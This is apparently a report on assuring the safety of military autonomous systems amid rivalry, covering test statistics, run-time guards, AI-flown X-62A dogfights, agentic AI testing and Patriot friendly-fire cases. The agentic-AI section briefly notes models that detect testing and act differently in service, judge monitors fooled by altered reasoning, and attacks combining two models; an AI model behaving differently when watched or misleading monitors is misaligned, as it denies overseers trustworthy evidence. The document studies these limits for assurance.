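# Trustworthiness and Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems Under International Competition

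## Trust, risk and assurance in autonomous systems: the basic ideas

An autonomous system is a machine or program that, once started, chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Armed forces use such systems to steer vehicles, search images, shoot down missiles and, in a few cases, decide what to attack. Safety assurance means establishing whether people have good reason to rely on these systems. States do this while rivals build systems of their own, and each side worries that the other will field them first.

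Suppose a company offers a commander a drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself. The drone has passed its trials, but they took place on a desert range in clear weather, and nobody tried to jam it. Intelligence officers think a rival may have something similar within the year. The commander must decide whether to take the drone now or wait for six more months of testing, and people may die either way.

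Real deadlines can also be tight. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the US Department of Defense wants a new headquarters for its scattered drone programmes to be working by October 1, 2027, ten months after the memo's date.

### Systems, weapons and advice

Many autonomous systems are civilian. The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, cited mining vehicles that load, haul and dump using satellite positioning and obstacle sensors.

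An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person activates it, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s and seeks out and destroys enemy radars, arguably fits this definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. In 2017, according to the World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here*, most such weapons were defensive, supervised by people, and meant to fire on their own only when an attack came too fast for a human to respond.

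A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or plans for a person to approve. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which assembles intelligence for targeting, fits this definition as long as a person actually approves its proposals. In *Defining Autonomy*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that software for picking targets and assigning drones to them will soon operate without an operator's approval, and that the Pentagon should then treat the software itself as a weapon system.

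The definition of an autonomous weapon given above follows the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. Other governments define the term differently. In 2017 Britain reserved it for systems that can understand a commander's higher-level intent, which a drone homing on radar signals could hardly do. So one government could truthfully deny having autonomous weapons while owning the same weapon that another government calls autonomous.

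### Autonomy by function

Treating autonomy as a property of particular functions, rather than of a whole machine, removes much of the confusion about it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) took this approach in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), for which it catalogued 381 military systems. A drone may navigate and identify vehicles by itself but still wait for a person before it fires. The distinction mattered to SIPRI because autonomous navigation may raise few ethical or legal problems, while autonomous targeting raises many.

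Military writers describe the human role in similar terms. With a human "in the loop", the weapon engages only what an operator has selected. With a human "on the loop", the weapon acts by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. "Out of the loop" means nobody intervenes after activation.

The same hardware can move between these arrangements. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. But according to Just Security, the company's chief executive described a stricter practice in a 2023 interview, in which the operator must decide whether to attack or abort once the drone has found a possible target. A policy change could remove that step without anyone rebuilding the drone.

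To see how such a change affects safety, suppose the recognition software mistakes a civilian truck for a missile launcher once in every 50 sightings, and the operator catches nine of every ten mistakes. One sighting in 500 then ends in a wrongful strike. Without the operator, one in 50 does, even though the software is just as accurate. Evidence that the drone was safe with an operator is therefore only weak evidence that it is safe without one.

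In a less obvious case, the operator stays in place, but months of smooth running make him careless, and he now catches only half the mistakes. Wrongful strikes rise to one in 100 sightings, five times the original rate, even though the machine and the policy have not changed.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system. Trustworthiness is the degree to which the system merits that reliance in its actual conditions of use. A careless operator trusts software more than it merits. People can also trust a system too little, as when a crew refuses to use equipment that would have served it well.

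Lee and See gave examples of both errors in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in the journal *Human Factors*. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* kept relying on an automated navigation system after it had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so did not benefit from them. Researchers call the first error misuse and the second disuse.

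Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour that depends only partly on trust. An operator may trust an automatic system but leave it switched off because he has no time to set it up. People's use of a machine is therefore an imperfect measure of how much they trust it.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches a system's trustworthiness. Lee and See also wanted good "resolution", meaning that trust should change as the system's capability changes. An operator who has the same moderate confidence in a targeting aid in clear weather and in thick fog may be about right on average over a year but still trust it too much or too little on most days.

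Many people besides the operator have to judge how far to trust an autonomous system. The Defense Science Board listed commanders, designers, testers, policymakers, lawmakers and the American public, and warned that both over-trust and under-trust would lead the military to misapply its systems. Most of these people will never use these systems themselves, so they have to rely on what others tell them.

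### Risk

Risk combines the likelihood of a harmful event with its severity. If a surveillance drone gets lost once in 100 flights, the only loss may be the drone. An armed drone that gets lost over a town once in 10,000 flights could well be the greater risk. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives the average harm, which is useful for comparing options but can mislead, since a frequent nuisance and a rare disaster may have the same average.

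With weapons, people most fear what the Pentagon calls an "unintended engagement", which is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. The term also covers harm to bystanders beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

The likelihood and severity of harm depend on where a machine is used as well as on the machine itself. SIPRI found in 2017 that the performance of automatic targeting fell rapidly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. Sensors and software have improved a great deal since then, but any system's success rate still applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. Slides on the US military's safety standard, made available by the NDIA (2014), an American defence industry association, told engineers to look for hazards in the intended use, the surroundings and the points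 where people interact with the machine, as well as in the hardware and software.

An enemy can also cause an autonomous system to fail. The Pentagon's definition of "failure" in Directive 3000.09 includes jamming, decoys, false signals, cyber-attacks and supply-chain tampering, as well as coding errors and human mistakes. The Defense Science Board said that one reason the Pentagon cannot simply rely on commercial technology is that few commercial systems face an intelligent opponent trying to defeat them. Testers can estimate how often bad weather will occur, but an opponent will look for the conditions in which a weapon fails and then create them. A fault that appeared once in 1,000 trials may appear every day once an opponent has found it.

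Refusing to use a weapon also carries risk. A ship whose automatic guns do not fire may be hit by a missile they would have stopped. The Pentagon acknowledged this in the directive. It defined minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission, and expressly stated that this does not mean never firing.

### Assurance and its vocabulary

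Assurance is justified confidence that a system is safe and fit for its use, and also the work of producing that confidence. It differs from trust because it requires justification. A commander who trusts a drone because a salesman was persuasive has no assurance, even if the drone works well.

An assurance case is a structured set of claims, evidence and arguments linking the evidence to the claims. Engineers call it a safety case when the claims concern safety. For the commander's drone, one claim might be that it will not attack outside its assigned area. The evidence might be 400 flights in which it never did, and the argument would have to give some reason to think that conditions on those flights resemble those in the coming war.

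Test and evaluation provides much of the evidence for assurance. Testers gather data on how a system behaves under stated conditions, and evaluators judge the data against stated criteria. The system's operating envelope is the range of conditions in which they have shown it to work. The Defense Science Board wanted designers to make it easy for people to tell when a deployed system had left its envelope and to respond. Run-time assurance is one way to act on this. A monitor tracks an untrusted controller and switches control to a simpler, verified one before the system crosses a safety limit.

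Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification fits the real need. Suppose the specification requires a drone to recognise tanks at two kilometres in daylight, but the unit buying it fights mostly at night. Verification would establish whether the drone meets the daylight requirement, and validation would show that the requirement doesn't fit the unit's needs.

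Treaty verification is a different activity with a similar name. In it, one state checks that another is keeping an agreement, such as a promise not to field weapons that choose human targets. The inspectors would work for a foreign government, and the weapon's owner might want to limit what they learn.

None of these terms settles how much assurance is enough. Directive 3000.09 requires testing to give "sufficient confidence", and the Pentagon assigned one of its under secretaries to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The military's safety standard, quoted in *System Safety* by Fairley, Pyster and Squires, aims at "acceptable risk" within the constraints of operational effectiveness, time and cost. Because time is one of those constraints, officials who come to believe they have less of it can accept more risk without departing from the standard.

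### What rivalry might change

International competition could affect assurance in three ways. The most obvious is that it raises the value of speed. Another month of trials is worthwhile if the accidents it prevents outweigh the losses from a month without the weapon, and a dangerous rival makes those losses larger. When the Pentagon ordered faster work on defences against drones, a spokesperson contrasted "slow-moving bureaucracy" with a "fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). In a letter to the defense secretary that June, US senator Gallego (2026) had raised the opposite concern, asking how the department would limit the dangers if a rewritten Directive 3000.09 sped up fielding and compressed testing.

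Testing can help a military adopt autonomous systems sooner, even though it takes time. The Defense Science Board urged the Pentagon to adopt autonomy faster because adversaries were advancing too, but it also held that, outside extreme cases, the military would not adopt systems it did not trust. On that view, good testing helps build the trust a force needs to put a weapon into use. A capable enemy is also a reason to test harder against jamming and deception. Whether competition strengthens or weakens testing in practice is an empirical question.

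Rivalry also gives armed forces a sound reason to keep test results secret, since a full account of where a weapon fails would help an enemy to defeat it. The same secrecy can cover up poor testing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), senior American officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing lethal autonomous weapons. Even after a weapon is used in battle, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it acted autonomously. A United Nations panel reported that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator, which led some analysts to call them fully autonomous. CEPA's *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI* notes that the panel could offer no evidence that the drones had acted autonomously, and that the manufacturer says a human must approve each attack.

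Finally, rivalry makes each side guess at the other's future capabilities, because weapons take years to develop and a government that plans around what its rival has today will be late. The Congressional Research Service reports that American officials have said the United States may be "compelled" to build lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Such a policy depends on estimating competitors' capabilities accurately. A state that overestimates them may cut its testing short unnecessarily, and if it underestimates them, its forces may face a weapon they cannot counter.

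Even the current level of autonomy in fielded systems is hard to establish. Bondar and Mande write in one passage that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, though Russia has come closest with its V2U. In another, they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Their argument for moving quickly relies on the second claim.

The evidence on these questions comes from people in different fields who seldom read one another's work. Engineers analyse and test autonomous systems, and accident investigators reconstruct what went wrong with those in service. Psychologists use experiments and surveys to study how far people rely on automated advice. Theorists build mathematical models of races in which each competitor chooses how much safety to give up for speed. Historians and intelligence analysts can compare old forecasts of rivals' weapons with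 what the rivals turned out to have. Government documents and audits record what officials required of testers and what the testers had the staff to do. Comparisons between states show whether others facing similar threats chose differently. Arms control specialists study whether one state could check another's systems without learning its secrets.

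## What testing and engineering analysis can prove

If a drone flies 300 mock patrols without failing, testers can easily calculate a level that its failure rate is probably below, but they have not shown that it cannot fail.

### The arithmetic of clean trials

Let p be the chance that the drone fails in any one trial. Assume that p stays the same throughout and that no trial affects another. The drone gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the n at which a drone with failure rate p would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

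(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is about −p, so n is about 3/p.

For a failure rate of 1%, the rule gives 300 trials. If the drone failed one time in 100 or more often, it would complete 300 trials without a failure less than one time in 20. This is what "95% confidence" means here. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the drone's failure rate is below 1%, because that chance also depends on what the testers had reason to believe before the trials.

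Allowing for one failure raises the number of trials needed to claim the same 1% to about 475. Testers also have to fix the number of trials in advance, because a team that keeps testing until its record looks good is more likely to succeed by luck.

Testing is a practical way to establish many useful claims. Showing that a targeting aid causes a wrongful strike in fewer than one in 500 sightings, for example, would take about 1,500 trials without a wrongful strike. But engineers have set a limit of one failure in a billion hours for critical aircraft systems. Showing that a system meets that limit would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years of operation.

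*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers aircraft software that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testing one copy would take over a million years, on average, to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but the paper notes that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

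Butler and Finelli also examined a popular shortcut, in which engineers fix each fault as it appears, plot how fast the failure rate is falling, and extrapolate. Using data from an earlier experiment on six programs, they estimated that just finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood likewise concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can scientifically claim for software is "relatively modest".

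Slow systems are a partial exception, which matters for software that advises commanders. If a program receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they could in principle reach Butler and Finelli's standard in 1.3 years. But someone also has to decide whether each answer was right, which may take far longer than a tenth of a second if the question is where an enemy will attack next.

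Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND research institute, does the same calculation for driverless cars. The death rate on American roads is about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would support a similar claim about the injury rate.

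A car company can collect hundreds of millions of miles of driving data by putting its cars into public service, but this exposes the public to the risk the company wanted to measure. Weapons makers have a harder time collecting data from routine use, because an armed drone may go for years without attacking anything.

### When an enemy chooses the conditions

The RAND figures prompted an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers. One engineer observed that about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Thomas (2016) added the condition that the cars must face "the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers.

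A failure rate is an average over many conditions, weighted by how often each occurs, so a rate measured in testing predicts the rate in use only if the conditions occur about as often in both. An enemy will deliberately change how often they occur. Suppose a drone misidentifies a truck half the time when the truck has a certain reflective panel on its roof, and almost never otherwise. If one truck in 1,000 on the test range has such a panel, the drone will fail about once in 2,000 trials. If the enemy then fits the panel to every truck, the same drone will fail half the time. Running ten times as many trials on the same range would have measured the failure rate there more precisely, but would not have predicted the rate against this enemy.

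Testers can ask a team to attack a drone as an enemy would. Engineers can then fix any fault the team finds. If the team finds nothing, the testers have learned only that this team could not defeat this drone in the time it had. They cannot use that result to calculate how often the drone would fail against an enemy who has captured one and has a year to study it.

### Ways round the limit

Engineers can support stronger claims than trials alone would allow by replacing some of the trials with assumptions, but those claims are only as reliable as the assumptions.

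The simplest method is to claim less. A maker who promises only that a drone works over open water, by day, in winds below 12 metres per second needs to test it only in those conditions. Restricting the operating envelope is honest and cheap, but it leaves the drone unusable in some places where a commander may want it, and an enemy who learns of the restriction can exploit it by attacking at night.

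Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input that satisfies stated assumptions. Engineers might prove, for example, that a drone's flight software never commands a turn tighter than its wings can bear. Trials can't establish this, because they only sample the inputs. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, warned that such proofs are feasible only if designers build the system to suit them. This favours small components with simple jobs.

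Proofs of correctness work poorly for image recognition. Engineers can prove some things about what a recognition program calculates, but they have no complete specification to prove it against, because nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what distinguishes a missile launcher from a truck. A proof also relies on assumptions that it doesn't check. For example, flight software may be proven correct on the assumption that it receives the drone's true position. If an enemy feeds it a false one, the drone may crash even though the proof contains no mistake.

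Simulated trials are inexpensive, but they cover only situations that somebody thought to include. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, used crashes of self-driving cars in California in 2023 to show how much they can miss. Half were possible false detections, in which a car braked hard for an obstacle that did not exist and another vehicle hit it from behind. A further 33% followed unexpected actions by other people. Missed detections accounted for 10% and bad plans for 7%. Developers had anticipated only these last two kinds of crash, and discovered the kinds that made up the other 83% on the road.

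The figure for false detections is uncertain because some of the self-driving cars may have braked for good reason. About 30% of human drivers' crashes also involve being hit from behind. Even so, the developers had clearly missed a large class of failures, and Cummings has a strong case for building physical ranges to test military AI. An Air Force Research Laboratory official made a similar point about AI pilots trained in simulators, calling it critical to fly them as well to find out where the simulator and the real aircraft differ.

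### Run-time assurance

Engineers use run-time assurance when they cannot prove that a complicated controller is safe. They add a monitor, a backup manoeuvre they have verified, and a rule for when to switch to it.

Suppose a drone must stay above 100 metres. Many times a second, the monitor reads its height and speed and calculates what would happen if the backup took over now. The backup is a steady pull-up, which slows the drone's descent by 5 metres per second every second. If the drone is sinking at 20 metres per second, the pull-up will use 40 metres of height (20² divided by twice 5), and a half-second delay in the controls will use another 10. The guard must therefore take over at 150 metres. At 160 metres the original controller may carry on, however strangely it is flying. Once the drone has levelled out, the guard can hand control back.

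Engineers now have to verify only the guard, and the maker can update the original controller without redoing the proof. But the proof holds only if the numbers in it are accurate. If a heavy load limits the drone to slowing its descent by 4 metres per second every second, the pull-up will take 50 metres instead of 40, and the drone will sink to 90 metres even though every part of the guard worked as designed.

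Some fighter aircraft already have a system like this. When it predicts that an F-16 will hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up.

A sudden takeover can disrupt a manoeuvre that was nearly safe. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler guard on the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified for experiments. They expressed each limit as a function, h, that is positive while the aircraft is within the limit. The guard predicted the aircraft's path under the backup manoeuvre and found the lowest value of h along that path. It also checked that the path ended in a state from which the backup could keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. As the margin shrank, the guard gave the backup's commands more weight and the pilot's less, on a scale from 0 to 1.

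Over five flights in September 2024, a human pilot tried to break through an aircraft's limits on altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft completed all 14 planned tests. It stayed within the set altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and it kept out of a forbidden area while the pilot rolled towards it. However, it exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g because the engineers had used a simplified model of how the controls respond. It also bobbed near the altitude limits as the balance of control between the pilot and the backup shifted.

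A determined pilot is a reasonable substitute for a misbehaving AI, but an AI might try combinations of commands that no pilot would. An earlier paper, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), did put a guard of this kind around a neural network, but only in a simulated X-62A.

Run-time assurance suits limits that instruments can measure, such as height and position, but helps much less with choosing targets. It could stop a drone from firing outside a set area. To stop the drone from firing at an ambulance inside that area, it would have to recognise the ambulance, which is the same ability that nobody could verify in the drone itself. Run-time assurance also needs a safe action to fall back on. A drone can usually hold its fire, but a ship under missile attack may have no safe alternative to shooting.

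### What the X-62A dogfights showed

The US Air Force had already let AI fly a fighter, the X-62A. The AI pilots began in simulators, where they beat human pilots five times out of five. At that stage, developers had not trained them to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024).

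DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the ACE programme with the Air Force. The programme's AI agents made their first real flights in early December 2022 (DARPA, *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023). DefenseScoop (2024) counted 21 flights by September 2023. Over those flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software (Kohler, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, 2024).

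In September 2023 the X-62A spent two weeks in mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The tests started with defensive flying and moved on to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI at any time, but Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights.

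The programme's manager said the purpose was to show that the team could test AI safely in air combat. The flights did show that, but they did not establish how reliable the AI was. Even if all 21 flights had used the same software and no safety pilot had ever needed to take over, the failure rate could still have been as high as 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. In fact the software kept changing, so each version was tested on only a few flights.

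Officials also refused to tell Defense News how often the AI had won. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the X-62A's flights did not include real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents or any mission other than air-to-air combat. The lack of uncooperative opponents matters because a human opponent who wants the test to go well is not looking for the AI's worst weakness.

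Much of the safety came from the human pilots and equipment around the AI, and the equipment also saved time. An official at the Air Force Research Laboratory said the aircraft's safety trip system let teams fly an AI pilot, change it and fly it again within hours. This time saving gives a military under time pressure a good reason to fund safeguards early.

### An assurance case for a patrol drone

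Imagine an unarmed drone that patrols a harbour beside an airport. The main danger is that it will stray into the path of landing aircraft. A simple assurance case might look like this:

- **Main claim:** on daytime patrols in winds below 12 metres per second, the drone will enter the landing path less than once in 10,000 flights.
- **First supporting claim:** its controller rarely heads for the landing path. In 600 test patrols it never did, so the rate is probably below 0.5%.
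- **Second supporting claim:** if the controller does head that way, a separate guard will turn the drone back. Testers deliberately steered it at the boundary 300 times, and the guard always worked, so it probably fails less than 1% of the time.
- **Argument:** the drone can enter the landing path only if both the controller and the guard fail. Multiplying 0.5% by 1% gives 0.005%, or one flight in 20,000.

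The testers have 95% confidence in each rate, so they can have at least 90% confidence in both together. They used 900 flights, whereas showing a rate of one in 20,000 by ordinary patrols alone would have taken about 60,000.

But the multiplication is valid only if the guard is no more likely to fail when the controller fails. Suppose both get the drone's position from the same satellite signals. An enemy who fakes those signals can give both a position that is half a mile off, and they will then fail together, however good the guard's record is. Butler and Finelli found the same weakness in systems that rely on several separately written programs. Engineers calculate very low failure rates for such systems by assuming that the programs fail independently, but no feasible experiment can confirm that assumption at such low rates.

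The designers could give the guard its own way of finding its position, or the case could exclude places where an enemy might fake the signals. A reviewer who checked only the flight records would see no need for either, because nothing is wrong with the records.

Even a sound assurance case may not persuade everyone. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) found that each American armed service sets its own standard for how much evidence a case needs. If the Air Force certifies a program that predicts engine faults, the Navy does not have to read the Air Force's case before starting its own evaluation. Such duplication is awkward for a department whose January 2026 strategy requires much faster adoption of AI.

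### Why agents strain the argument

A safety case is harder to make for an AI agent than for the harbour drone, which does one job. An agent is an AI model with memory, access to tools and the ability to pursue a goal through many steps, sometimes by giving tasks to other agents. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use agents to search intelligence continuously and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing".

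In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) asked how much such testing could establish. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions about the system under test that underlie these practices, and concluded that agents weaken all of them.

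| What established testing assumes | How an agent weakens the assumption |
| --- | --- |
| Testers can sort its possible behaviour into classes and sample each class | It invents new sequences of actions, and two that look alike may have very different consequences |
| Testers know what inputs it will receive | It chooses which sources to consult |
| Its links to other systems are fixed | It can gain tools and helper agents after certification |
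| Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | Small early differences grow over many steps, and memory can link one run to the next |
| Test results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Its memory can change its behaviour while its software stays the same |
| Its objective is fixed | It reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole | Agents influence one another through messages they write as they go |
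| A person can supervise it | It is hard to understand and may act faster than a person can check |

The 3/p rule applies only to independent trials from a stable process. Suppose testers run an agent 300 times without a failure, in 30 batches of ten, and the runs in each batch share a memory that makes them all succeed or all fail. The testers have only 30 independent trials, so they can claim a failure rate below about 10% rather than 1%.

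An agent's memory can also make old test results misleading. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that tracks ships at sea and passes its record of them from one watch to the next. It stores its inferences alongside what the sensors detected, and the officer taking over cannot tell them apart. Over time, the agent may come to behave quite differently from when it passed the tests, but current practice doesn't prompt a retest because nobody has installed new software.

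In that example, the claim may be clear and the test results accurate, but it is a mistake to infer from those results how the agent behaves now. This is why Richard and colleagues call the argument, rather than the evidence, the weak link. More tests of the original agent would not repair the inference, so testers could complete every required test and still know little about the agent in service. Current models also often detect that they are being tested and may therefore behave differently in service, which weakens the inference further.

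Richard and colleagues still see a use for testing agents, and they propose ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support as methods improve.

Three are about what an agent may do. Testers would show that the agent merits trust in one limited role, that they can spot an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks acceptable, and that software checks the most consequential actions against explicit rules before the agent takes them. Richard and colleagues model the limited role on driverless cars, whose makers specify the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself, but they admit that military conditions are harder to list in advance. Testers can use a second AI model to judge whether a plan is unsafe, but such judges are easy to mislead. In one study that Richard and colleagues cite, changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions alone raised the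 judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. Checking actions against explicit rules is a form of run-time assurance, and it works best for simple prohibitions. A commander's goal stated in ordinary language is too vague to support a proof.

Another three are about changes over time. Testers would show that they can tell a real change in behaviour from normal variation between runs. They would also show that they can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was a sensible response to events, and that they can correct faulty information everywhere the agent has stored it. One suggestion is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as certified, feed it some of the inputs the working agent receives and see how far the two have diverged.

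The remaining four apply to groups of agents. Testers would show that their confidence in the individual agents also holds for the group, that they can observe messages between agents, that they can trace a failure to its origin, and that they can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, but less than 3% of the time from either model alone.

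Richard and colleagues left human supervision as a whole for later research, and none of the ten claims covers it. Where evidence is missing, they would set conditions under which approval expires and make a named person or office responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Some evidence would come only from monitoring the agent in service, so officials would have to keep reviewing whether it should remain in use.

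Richard and colleagues inferred these weaknesses from how agents and tests work, and did not test any agents. They also relied on public documents, and secret programmes may have solved some of the problems. Many of their proposed methods are new, and nobody has validated them in military command. Even so, their point about memory is hard to dispute, because if only declared changes trigger a retest, an agent that changes without a declaration will not be retested.

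### Borrowed words and missing numbers

This leaves open how low a failure rate should be. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning that they use the language of safety engineering, such as "safety case", while abandoning the thresholds that went with it.

In older safety engineering practice, society first decides how much risk it will accept, and engineers then try to show that a system stays within that limit. In the middle of an arms race, Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers also grade safety functions by how often they may fail when needed. The lowest grade allows failure up to 10% of the time, and the highest no more than 0.01%. Demonstrating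 those limits by testing alone would take about 30 trials without a failure for the lowest grade and 30,000 for the highest.

AI companies, by contrast, have promised that their models will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, without defining catastrophe or giving a probability. Khlaaf and Myers West also object to general tests of ability. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not on how well it does in general tests. Khlaaf and Myers West blame talk of an arms race with China for making weaker standards seem acceptable, and warn that military buyers may see familiar safety terms and assume they guarantee the usual protection.

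Defenders of the newer methods can answer some of this criticism. A company releasing a general-purpose model cannot foresee every use, so it cannot analyse hazards as an aircraft maker would, but broad tests may at least warn it of dangerous abilities. Butler and Finelli also showed that testing could not confirm the strictest of the old thresholds. The narrower claims of Richard and colleagues would cover an agent only in a specific military role, much as Khlaaf and Myers West want.

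That reply deals with the methods better than with the missing numbers. Richard and colleagues deliberately let the authority that fields a system decide what risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West show that companies have often failed to state a threshold, but not that they have lowered one. The difference may not matter much to testers, because they can't calculate how many trials are enough without a value for p.

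Engineering analysis cannot predict what officials will do when a rival seems close and the tests are unfinished. If the harbour drone gets a new controller, an engineer can explain why the 600 patrols flown with the old one no longer count. The deadlines, budget and leadership of the office in charge will determine whether it pays for another 600 patrols and whether it grounds the drone until they are done. Investigations of systems that went wrong in service, such as the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, offer better evidence about how officials make such decisions.

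## What accident investigations found

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks targets by radar and fires missiles at them from the ground. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its main job was to stop ballistic missiles. A Defense Science Board task force (2005) counted nine Iraqi missiles that threatened areas Patriot was protecting, and judged that Patriot had stopped eight of them and probably the ninth. In the same few weeks, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, and an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery.

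Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only when an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes Patriot an autonomous weapon system with a human on the loop. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, traced the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He thought automatic firing was reasonable for Safeguard, which would have been used only in a nuclear war, but not for Patriot, which operates in lower and more crowded airspace.

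### The Tornado

Early on March 23, 2003, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence. Both men aboard the Tornado died, and the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

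The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004). Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, mentions less than ten seconds, and The Cove's *Lessons learned* gives three minutes, measured from the computer's classification to the destruction of the aircraft. The board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, so its figure is probably the best one for the decision itself.

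The computer misclassified the Tornado as a missile because its criteria for identifying missiles were very broad. Programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, rather than on the ones Iraq might have had, and a descending Tornado fit the criteria. The board thought if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

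The board listed eight contributory factors. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could also have challenged the aircraft with a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board suspected that this isolation had also made it harder to get the codes. The missing equipment may therefore have weakened two safeguards, much as faked satellite signals could defeat both the harbour drone's controller and its guard.

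US Central Command, which ran the war, investigated too. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but concluded that the rules were not robust enough to protect friendly aircraft.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody died. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, writes that the missile destroyed the battery, while Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* mentions only a radar. Ding adds that pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. The Defense Science Board's full report is secret, and its public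 summary covers the incident in one sentence that doesn't describe what the Patriot's operators saw or how long anyone had to decide.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had tried to make another such accident less likely. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The computer could then track a target without firing, and people could check the target again before anyone made the launchers ready.

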